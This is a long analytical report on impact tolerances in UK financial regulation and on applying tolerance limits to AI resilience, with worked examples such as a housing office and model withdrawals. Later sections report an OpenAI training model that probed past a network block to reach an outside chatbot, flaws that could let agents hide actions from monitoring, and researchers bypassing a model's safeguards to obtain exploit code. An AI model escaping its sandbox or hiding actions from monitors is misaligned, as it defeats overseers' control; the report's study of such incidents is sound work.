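| Belief-dependent | Withdrawals a bank can survive, the supply of buyers in a market | News, rumour, what others seem to be doing | Days in calm times, hours in a panic |

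Designers can work from physical limits, as road engineers do. They can also work from staffing limits if managers keep remeasuring them. AI could make these measurements outdated sooner, because it changes both the cases and the tools staff use to read them.

A legal limit is known exactly while it is in force, but a parliament can change it quickly. In April 2020, Scotland extended its deadline for answering freedom-of-information requests from 20 to 60 working days, then restored the old deadline the next month. Rules can also stay the same for too long. Rasmussen estimated that American regulators needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, during which the technology could change completely. An office can therefore be well within an outdated limit and still be unsafe.

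Limits that depend on what people believe are a poor basis for design, because the measurement may be wrong by the time anyone uses it. Designers can sometimes make beliefs matter less. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent runs by removing the reason to join one. Suppose that in Diamond's example, insurance covers two-thirds of the depositors, including 50 of the 75 who don't need their money early. Those 50 have no reason to leave early, so at most 50 people withdraw even in a panic. Waiting then still pays $1.44, compared with $1.28 for leaving, so the uninsured have no reason to run either.

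The planner in that case only needs to know how many deposits are insured, and doesn't have to predict depositors' mood. With 94% of deposits uninsured, as at Silicon Valley Bank, the same calculation gives a maximum of 95 withdrawals, which is more than the 79 at which the bank runs out of money.

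## How UK financial regulators set tolerances in advance

British regulators require banks, insurers and other financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the maximum disruption to that service that the firm may allow. A bank, for example, must decide how long its customers could manage without its payment service, then show that it could restore the service within that time. It can set this limit even though nobody can measure how many withdrawals would break the bank next month. Firms set their tolerances before any disruption happens, on the assumption that it will.

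Three authorities wrote the rules together. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and the orderly working of markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Bank also supervises market infrastructure, such as clearing houses and payment systems. The authorities published the final rules in March 2021. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to identify their important services and set tolerances for them, and until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those tolerances.

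### From a service to a number of hours

A firm starts by listing its important business services. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) defines these as services to clients whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm, or could threaten the financial system or orderly markets. Payroll doesn't count because it serves the firm's own staff. "Mortgages" is too broad to count as one service, but access to an online mortgage account could qualify.

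The FCA sets the tolerance at the first point where harm becomes intolerable, which it describes as harm that consumers can't easily recover from. A customer who can't see her balance for an hour is only inconvenienced, but one whose deposit arrives late may permanently lose the house she was buying. Vision Zero similarly distinguishes injuries that heal, such as a broken wrist, from those that last.

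To find that point, the PRA suggests that a firm imagine the service is down for a certain time and judge the consequences. If they are bearable, the firm imagines longer disruptions until they are not. If the country's financial stability would be at risk after five days, the tolerance has to be within five days. The firm should ignore what might cause the disruption and how likely it is. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and a firm can add other measures, such as the number of payments interrupted. The tolerance has to hold at the busiest times too.

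Because the regulators protect different things, a service may have two tolerances. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm looks after securities for investors. Its customers may be unable to complete their trades after six hours of disruption, and after eight the damage to its reputation threatens the firm. The firm improves its systems to meet the six-hour limit, and so meets the eight-hour limit too.

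### A payment app with a two-hour limit

The FCA's fullest example is a fictional company, Firm A, whose customers hold money in an app and pay from it. The app handles about 3 million transactions a day, a quarter of them for users in Britain. On average, a two-hour outage would therefore interrupt about 62,500 British transactions.

Firm A sets its tolerance at two hours. Many customers pay bills through the app, and some may have no other way to manage their money. Customers whose accounts come without a card couldn't reach their money at all during an outage. The FCA doesn't require a separate tolerance for vulnerable customers, so a firm that sets the limit for its average customer could easily set it too high, just as a speed that is safe for the average adult can be too fast for a 70-year-old.

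These reasons justify a short limit, but not specifically two hours rather than one or three. To choose among those, the firm would have to estimate how harm grows with the length of an outage. Suppose one interrupted payment in 10,000 causes lasting harm if the outage ends within two hours, but one in 500 does if it lasts three, because more people miss a deadline. A two-hour outage would then cause lasting harm to about six people, and a three-hour outage to about 190. As with an injury risk curve, someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

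Next, Firm A maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that the service needs, including those of its suppliers. It then tests what would happen if it lost some of them, and finds that it is vulnerable because it relies on a single app and on a cloud company's servers. It builds a website as a second way into the accounts and looks for other cloud providers. A website on the same servers as the app would also fail if those servers failed, so the FCA tells firms not to rely on a substitute that shares the original's systems.

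Disruption continues after a system is repaired, because work has piled up during the outage. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations from May 2024, notes that firms commonly aim to recover well within their tolerance for this reason. Suppose 30,000 payments arrive each hour and the repaired system can process 50,000. After a 48-minute outage, 24,000 payments are waiting, and clearing them while new ones arrive takes another 72 minutes. If customers need the backlog cleared within two hours of the outage starting, the firm has 48 minutes to repair the system.

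A shortage of staff can also slow a firm's recovery. Another of the FCA's fictional firms handles insurance claims and has a tolerance of two days. The firm finds in tests that a subcontractor abroad couldn't restore the call centre in time, and that it has too few staff to handle the backlog of claims that would follow. It revises the contract and plans to bring in extra call handlers after an outage.

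### Severe but plausible scenarios

Firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. For market infrastructure, the scenarios are "extreme" but plausible, according to the PRA's *Operational Resilience*. The FCA lists five kinds of scenario to consider: corrupted data, the loss of buildings or key people, the failure of a supplier, trouble at other firms in the market, and the loss of technology. Testers can make a scenario harder by removing more resources or keeping them unavailable for longer.

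How often things go wrong doesn't affect a firm's tolerance, but it does affect which incidents the firm prepares for, because those must be "plausible". The contingency list behind the N-1 rule depends on probability in the same way. The PRA doesn't want firms to spend much time on the relative likelihood of incidents, but it accepts that some firms may exceed their tolerance if, for example, the power or telephone network fails.

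When a test shows that a firm would exceed its tolerance, the firm has to fix the weakness and test again. It can't pass the responsibility to a supplier, so a bank breaks the rule if a cloud company's failure keeps the bank's customers waiting longer than its tolerance allows.

### Starting from the failure

In reverse stress testing, a firm starts with a failure and works out what could cause it, whereas in an ordinary stress test it starts with an event, such as a fire in a data centre, and checks whether the service would survive. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators began requiring many firms to reverse stress test their whole business by working out what would make it unviable. Under the impact tolerance rules, the PRA similarly expects firms to test scenarios in which they think they would exceed their tolerance, and the FCA wants them to find out how severe a disruption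 has to be before that happens.

Suppose a bank has 20 technicians, and each needs 15 minutes to repair a crashed computer. Together they can repair 80 an hour, or 160 within a two-hour tolerance. If the service needs all its computers, any event that crashes more than 160 at once will exceed the tolerance. The bank can then look for events that could crash that many. Ordinary hardware faults almost never would, but a faulty software update sent to every machine could. The bank can protect itself by updating no more than 160 computers at a time. It doesn't need a record of bad updates to work this out, but someone does have to think of updates as a possible cause.

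### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software many firms run on Windows machines, crashed computers around the world. TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million machines and cites an estimate of $1.15 billion in banking losses. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

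British financial firms came through the CrowdStrike outage fairly well. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports minimal harm to consumers, although some affected firms also served other financial firms, which spread the disruption. Firms that had mapped their important services knew which systems to restore first, and those that had rehearsed the failure of several services at once also benefited. Cash helped some customers, and National Technology News' *Financial firms warned to prepare for tech outages after CrowdStrike chaos* reports a jump in withdrawals on the morning of the outage.

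The FCA has an interest in finding that its rules worked, and it had no comparison group of similar firms without maps or tests. Luck also played a part, because firms differed in how much they relied on CrowdStrike. But a map would plausibly help staff decide which of thousands of crashed computers to restore first.

The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them in stages. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Firms also considered running some devices on a different operating system, so that one fault couldn't stop them all.

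### A year after the deadline

In May 2024, ten months before the final deadline, the FCA found that firms had set a wide range of tolerances and given little explanation of when harm would become intolerable. Most used time as their only measure. The FCA saw little evidence that firms had tested what they would do for customers during the repair. Some had left services off their lists because they expected customers to go to a competitor, but customers couldn't do that if the same supplier's failure had also stopped the competitor.

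The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), published a year after the deadline, describes good progress. Firms had paid for standby data centres and backups that an attacker can't alter. *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the FCA saw good practice in how firms chose and justified their tolerances.

However, the FCA also recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. These are among the main dangers the rules were meant to cover, and firms were supposed to be ready for them by March 2025. The deadline evidently led firms to invest, but not all of them complied fully. The FCA's findings also rest on firms' self-assessments, which are more likely to overstate their readiness than understate it. New rules on reporting incidents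 may provide better evidence. They take effect in March 2027, according to SureCloud, which sells compliance software.

### Suppliers that many firms share

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is narrower than the British rules but more detailed. It deals with information technology, whereas the British rules also cover the loss of a firm's building or key staff. DORA prescribes how firms manage technology risks and report serious incidents, and some firms must let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. *One year in*, a commentary by the software vendor Decision Focus, argues that the two sets of rules differ in terminology but not in substance. That is fair about testing and suppliers, but the British rules put more emphasis on how long customers can wait. DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee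 critical technology suppliers, and they have designated 19 so far, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

Britain has a similar scheme for "critical third parties". In July 2026, the Treasury designated four cloud providers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that it designated five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the committee welcomed the first four designations but said that specific AI firms might also have to be designated.

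UK financial firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for AI. Suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey described in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

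These figures are hard to reconcile with the duty to map. Under the FCA's 2021 policy, a firm should review its arrangements, and change them where necessary, if a supplier won't provide enough information to show that the firm can stay within tolerance. The regulators have mostly left AI suppliers to these general rules. In a 2026 reply to the Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said that a forum it runs with the FCA and industry was working on the risk of many firms depending on the same model providers.

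### Who chooses the number

Because firms set their own tolerances, they are tempted to choose ones they can already meet. A bank that needs eight hours to restore a service has good reason to decide that its customers can wait eight hours. The tolerance then reflects what the bank's computers can do instead of what its customers need, much as California's speed limits reflected how fast people already drove. When firms asked for benchmarks and a clearer definition of intolerable harm, the FCA replied that harm varies between firms and that they were best placed to judge it. A firm's board must approve the tolerance, and the firm must justify it in writing, but the thin explanations of 2024 suggest that these checks were weak at first. Even the FCA's third fictional firm, an asset manager, doesn't set a tolerance in hours, though the rules require one. It instead uses a £30 million limit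 for compensating customers for trading errors.

The FCA's reply is reasonable for specialised services, whose users may have little in common. It is less convincing for ordinary payments, because someone whose wages don't arrive suffers the same harm whichever bank is at fault. A common limit is possible for payments, since the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set one for the whole system, requiring that they should be complete by the end of the day they are due.

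Each tolerance also applies to a single disruption. If Firm A's app failed for 110 minutes every week, its customers would be without it for about 95 hours a year, yet the firm would never exceed its two-hour tolerance. A second limit, on total hours of disruption a year, would cover this case.

Another criticism is that firms base their scenarios on familiar events. The PRA suggests using past incidents and near misses. In 2026 the FCA recommended testing for events like the previous year's outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and the cyber attacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op. Accident history therefore shapes the choice of tests, even though it plays no part in setting the tolerance.

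Firms can avoid much of this problem by testing the loss of a resource instead of simulating a particular accident. A bank that can manage for 12 hours without its cloud provider can do so whether the cause is a fire, a bug or something nobody has thought of. These tests work less well when a service keeps running but produces wrong results. The PRA treats such a service as outside its tolerance, but the firm has to notice the fault before it can respond. If a payment system sends wrong amounts for three days before anyone notices, the firm will have exceeded a two-hour tolerance long before it starts the repair.

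## Applying tolerance limits to AI resilience

A road engineer starts from the force a body can take and works back to a speed. Someone preparing an institution for AI can work in the same order:

1. Choose a function that people depend on, and decide how badly it may fail before the harm becomes unacceptable.
2. Find the binding limit, which is the resource that runs out first as demand grows.
3. Express the load that AI could add in the same units as that limit, such as staff hours a week.
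4. If the load could exceed the limit, cap it, separate it from other work, add capacity or arrange a backup.
5. Test the arrangement, and measure again when the staff, the cases or the AI change.

The binding limit is easy to misidentify because it may lie outside the institution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work, which more runways would not have fixed.

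### A housing office with invented numbers

In this invented example, a city office decides applications for emergency housing. The city's tolerance limit is a wait of five working days before a caseworker takes up a household's application. Eight caseworkers each have 25 hours a week for this work. The office plans to use only 90% of that time, or 180 hours, because applications arrive unevenly. Each week 80 households apply, and each application takes two hours, so the load is 160 hours.

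The managers check what else could run out. Two senior officers must sign every refusal, and they can handle 60 a week but now receive 30. If AI brought in mostly hopeless applications, the senior officers' capacity would become the binding limit, but for now that limit is the caseworkers' hours.

The office has no record of an AI-driven surge in applications, but it can estimate the most it could receive. About 200 households in the city receive eviction notices each week, and few others could apply. The managers plan for 120 applications a week, each taking 2.5 hours because AI makes the letters longer. That comes to 300 hours of work a week, far above the limit.

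Capping the number of applicants would turn away people with nowhere to live, so the office limits the length of applications instead. A short form and a page limit cut the time per application to 1.8 hours and the weekly load to 216 hours. The office can now decide 100 applications a week, but 120 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a week and reaches 100, or five working days' work, after five weeks.

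Two caseworkers on loan from another department would add 45 usable hours a week, raising the office's capacity to 125 applications a week. They have to start within those five weeks. If they start at the end of that period, the queue shrinks by only five applications a week and takes 20 weeks to clear. If they start after one week, it takes four weeks. The city therefore has good reason to agree on the loan before any surge.

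The office could also reserve 30 hours a week for households with nowhere to sleep that night, so that a surge in other applications can't delay theirs. This would stop working if people learned to call every application urgent. In Germany's social courts, urgent applications rose much faster than ordinary claims.

If all 200 households applied, the office would fall behind by 75 applications a week even with the borrowed staff. As a backup, the city could give a temporary room to anyone who has waited five days and let them keep it until a caseworker decides. The city would eventually need about 75 more rooms each week, so the backup would last weeks rather than months.

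After that, the managers have to keep measuring. If the average time per application rises from 1.8 hours to two, 120 applications take 240 hours, and the office is over its limit again even though the number of applications hasn't increased.

The managers never needed to know how likely a surge was, but they would need that estimate to decide how much to spend in advance. This remains a weakness of the method, as it was for Vision Zero.

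### When a supplier withdraws a model

The office might prefer to buy an AI tool that summarises each application. Suppose this cuts the time per case from 1.8 hours to 1.1. The load falls to 132 hours, and the city might then move two of the eight caseworkers elsewhere, because six have 135 usable hours. The office is still within its limit, but it now depends on a model that somebody else can switch off. The N-1 rule from electricity grids would test whether the service could stay within its tolerance if any one model became unavailable.

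This happened in June 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff.

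If the housing office had relied on Fable 5 and kept only six caseworkers, it would have fallen back to 1.8 hours per case and decided 75 applications a week. The queue would have passed its five-day tolerance after about 12 days. With all eight caseworkers, the office could have lasted five weeks. The tool makes the office more resilient only if the city keeps some of the time it saves as spare capacity.

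Few services could have come to depend on a model that was three days old, so the disruption was probably small. But having accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own would not have given a customer a backup, because Anthropic had to restore access to the model on all four. Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, which blocked the behaviour that had worried the government but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic's system passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. These changes gave customers reason to test their services again before relying on the model.

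In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its models after one in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* dates the incident to 20 September and quotes OpenAI's decision to pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September instead, and reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore seems to have stopped OpenAI's own research rather than its customers' services.

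A customer should nevertheless plan for a similar pause that does reach products. A chatbot that only answers questions might carry on, while an agent that books appointments or moves money would stop. A contingency list for AI could include at least these losses:

| What the service loses | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| One model | An older model from the same supplier, if the customer has tested it |
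| Tool use | The same model giving advice, with staff carrying out the actions |
| One supplier | Another supplier's model, with capacity reserved in advance |
| All the most capable models | Simpler software, or staff working by hand |

### Whether two models are independent backups

The order applied to one company, so a customer with a rival's model ready could have kept working through those 19 days. But the reason for the order might have applied to the rivals too. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which has an interest in making the order look unnecessary, says every model it tested could produce the same code, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from other companies. If that is true, a government that applied one standard to every supplier would have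 withdrawn the customer's main model and its backup on the same day.

The remaining suppliers may also lack the capacity to take on another supplier's customers. Suppose three suppliers each handle 100 million requests a day and could handle 125 million. If one withdraws its model, the other two can take only 50 million of its 100 million requests, and the rest go unserved. Each customer may have tested the switch successfully, because each tested it alone. A hospital or benefits office would need a contract that reserves capacity for it.

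One model is less useful as a check on another when both make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second model repeats 40% of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 2%, eight times as many. The overlap between AI reviewers of *Nature* papers is a reason to expect some repetition, although that study measured criticisms of papers, not errors in general. An office can estimate how often its own models repeat each other's errors by giving both the same few hundred cases with known answers.

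Using models from two different companies helps protect against a failed data centre or a dispute with one supplier, but much less against a new law, a shortage of capacity or a mistake that both models learned from similar text. Staff who can still do the work by hand are the most independent backup, as long as there are enough of them.

### What existing resilience frameworks leave out

Several researchers have proposed ways to prepare society for AI, but they mostly don't say how much preparation is enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early case for preparing, made by Bernardi and colleagues in 2024. They argued that controlling what AI systems can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people release powerful systems without safeguards, so society should also adapt. They traced the chain of causes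 from an AI system to a harm, and sorted the interventions that could reduce the harm. This helps a planner see where to act, but she still has to find out how much strain society can withstand at each step.

To give governments something they could measure, Gandhi and colleagues built a framework that sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as stocks of medicine, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists. They used public data to try the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks.

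The trial identified some gaps, including in medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. But Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no definition of adequate resilience. Many of their sources were international rankings, which compare a country with other countries and not with the load it might face. A country ranked tenth in the world for health security could still run out of hospital beds in a week.

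A tolerance limit would supply the missing baseline for some indicators. An assessor could ask how many patients a country's stockpile would treat, for how long, and whether that would cover a specified attack until new supplies arrive, rather than just recording that the stockpile exists. This wouldn't produce a score for the whole country, because hours of electricity can't be added to doses of antibiotics. Planners could do without one, just as a road authority doesn't need an average score for its bridges and crossroads.

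*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. It defines 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly and whether it repairs the harm its agents cause. The researchers searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for evidence on these indicators. They found more evidence of measures that match what Microsoft sells, such as security products, than of measures that might cost the company money, such as compensating people or committing to emergency shutdowns.

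As Simons and colleagues acknowledge, this measures Microsoft's disclosures rather than its practices. The indicators also record whether a control exists but not how fast it works, which a designer needs to know. In OpenAI's incident, according to NDTV Profit, the automatic switch that should have stopped the model failed, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert. The model made only a handful of requests in that time, but the trading program in the earlier example, with a burst of 200 actions and a limit of 100 a minute, could have taken 15,200 actions. A company that has a stop button but responds slowly would satisfy the indicator and still allow all of those actions.

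Simons and colleagues also mention the objection that resilience passes responsibility to the people who have to cope. The objection is fair. In the housing example, the city pays for the extra caseworkers, while the companies whose products made long letters easy to write pay nothing. If AI companies had the responsibility that Vision Zero gives road designers, they would have to limit the load they can foresee, for example by capping how many forms an agent may submit in a day.

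Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. They list measures for each, such as separating computer networks so that an attack can't spread. They call present efforts "uneven and largely untested", with little evidence that most measures work against AI. That criticism also applies to designs based on tolerance limits. The individual parts of such designs have worked on roads and grids, but nobody has shown that a public office designed this way copes better with AI than one that wasn't.

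### Which AI hazards have a usable limit

The method needs a load that someone can count and a limit that stays still long enough to use.

| Hazard | Load | Limit | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods of submissions | Staff hours needed each week | Staff hours available | Good |
| Fast automated actions | Money at risk per minute | Largest bearable loss | Good |
| Dependence on a supplier | Hours without the model | Longest bearable interruption | Good |
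| Cyberattacks | Flaws to repair, hours of lost service | Repair capacity, longest bearable outage | Partial |
| A single catastrophic attack | People harmed in one event | No acceptable level | Poor |
| Persuasion | No agreed unit | Depends on what people believe | Poor |
| Slow loss of skill | Years of reliance on AI | Falls as skills fade | Poor |

The top three hazards all strain staffing, money or time, which institutions already measure. A new model may increase the load on an institution, but it doesn't change how many hours a caseworker has.

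Tolerance limits can be applied partly to cyberattacks. An organisation can decide how long it can manage without its computers and test whether it could restore them in time. Working out how many flaws it can repair is harder, because repairs depend on many people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew that attackers could exploit it, but they hadn't released a new version, so users still had the old one. The limit was how fast the correction reached users, so hiring more people to find flaws wouldn't have helped.

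For a catastrophic attack, such as the release of an engineered virus, the tolerable amount of harm is zero, as it was for the Swedish experts when they considered cars hitting pedestrians. Hospital capacity still matters, but it adds little time against something that spreads. If infections double every five days, a hospital that doubles its beds gains five days. Most of the effort has to go into prevention, such as the checks on orders for synthetic DNA that Bengio and colleagues list.

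*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that resilience work benefits from repeated attempts but offers few opportunities for them. This is a good reason to design before an attack happens, but it also means that nobody will know how well the design works until it is too late to change it.

Persuasion has no equivalent of delta-v, because no fixed number of messages changes a voter's mind, and a message that moves one person may annoy another. A voter's resistance to persuasion is a belief-dependent limit, which makes it a poor basis for design. But some consequences of persuasion do have usable limits. For example, an election office can work out how many worried callers it could answer in a day if a false rumour about polling stations spread.

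People who lose skills by relying on AI may not notice until the AI stops, because the work still gets done. As their skills decline, the limit itself falls. To detect part of this loss, the housing office could switch off its AI summaries for one day every few months and time the caseworkers. If cases that used to take 1.8 hours by hand now take 2.6, then 120 applications need 312 hours, and even eight caseworkers would exceed the five-day tolerance in less than two weeks. The managers would also need to plant errors to find out whether the caseworkers' judgement had got worse.

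### Attackers look for the limit nobody listed

One objection is that the analogy with roads fails where AI is most dangerous, because an attacker looks for unprotected weak points, while a car that skids off the road hits whatever is in its path. Suppose a system has 100 weak points and its designers have protected 95. A random fault hits an unprotected one 5% of the time. An attacker who can try them all is certain to find one by the 96th attempt, and AI makes each attempt take little effort. The attacker can also use the designers' list of foreseeable accidents to see which attacks to avoid.

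The model in OpenAI's September incident behaved this way, though nobody had told it to attack anything. When its searches for obscure information failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, and when the network blocked that, it probed for another way and found one. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed the model could not reach the internet. So the objection applies both to criminals and to AI systems doing ordinary work.

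Defenders of tolerance limits can reply that a limit holds whatever causes the load. Suppose a city's bank will pay out no more than £50,000 a day from the housing account unless a second official approves by telephone. Without that approval, the city can lose at most £50,000 in a day, whether the cause is a typing error, a stolen password or an AI agent that has misunderstood its instructions, and nobody has to foresee which it will be. Simons and colleagues similarly argue that resilience in general doesn't depend on listing failures in advance.

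The reply is right about the housing account, but only because the bank applies the cap where the money leaves, whichever route an attacker takes. A filter that blocks suspicious emails protects only one route. The cap can still fail in two ways. An attacker may get around it by persuading the second official or getting someone to raise the limit. Or he may do harm that nobody measured in pounds, such as publishing the addresses of tenants who are hiding from violent partners. Simons and colleagues therefore claim too much, since spare money and spare caseworkers don't help against a leak. Somebody still has to list the harms, even if she can leave out most of the causes.

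As with road injuries, that list is shorter than the list of causes and changes more slowly. Designers can also search for gaps. During its pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws, including the one in Brotli, and OpenAI says it fixed those in its own systems before training resumed. But in a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that the two organisations have not verified OpenAI's repairs to those weaknesses. A search like this removes some weak points without showing how many remain, so the cap next to the harm is still worth having.

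### What incident records are still needed for

Designers who work from limits still need incident records. Records reveal harms that nobody put on the list, as crash records did with the slippery road beside a bar. A limit alone doesn't show how likely a harm is, so records also help a city decide whether to spend money on the housing office or on cybersecurity.

Records can also test the boundary conditions. A company may believe that its two AI suppliers fail independently, but only a log of past outages would show how often both failed together. Simons and colleagues suggest checking their indicators against incident databases to see whether companies that satisfy more indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Gandhi and colleagues want incident data to learn how AI causes harm in practice and which indicators matter.

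More of this information may soon exist. Bengio and colleagues write that several large AI developers have signed a European code of practice that has them record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The reports will be more useful to designers if they include the load at the time, the capacity of whatever failed, and how long people took to respond. Unlike a model's error rate, the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed to stop a training run will remain relevant until the company changes its procedures.
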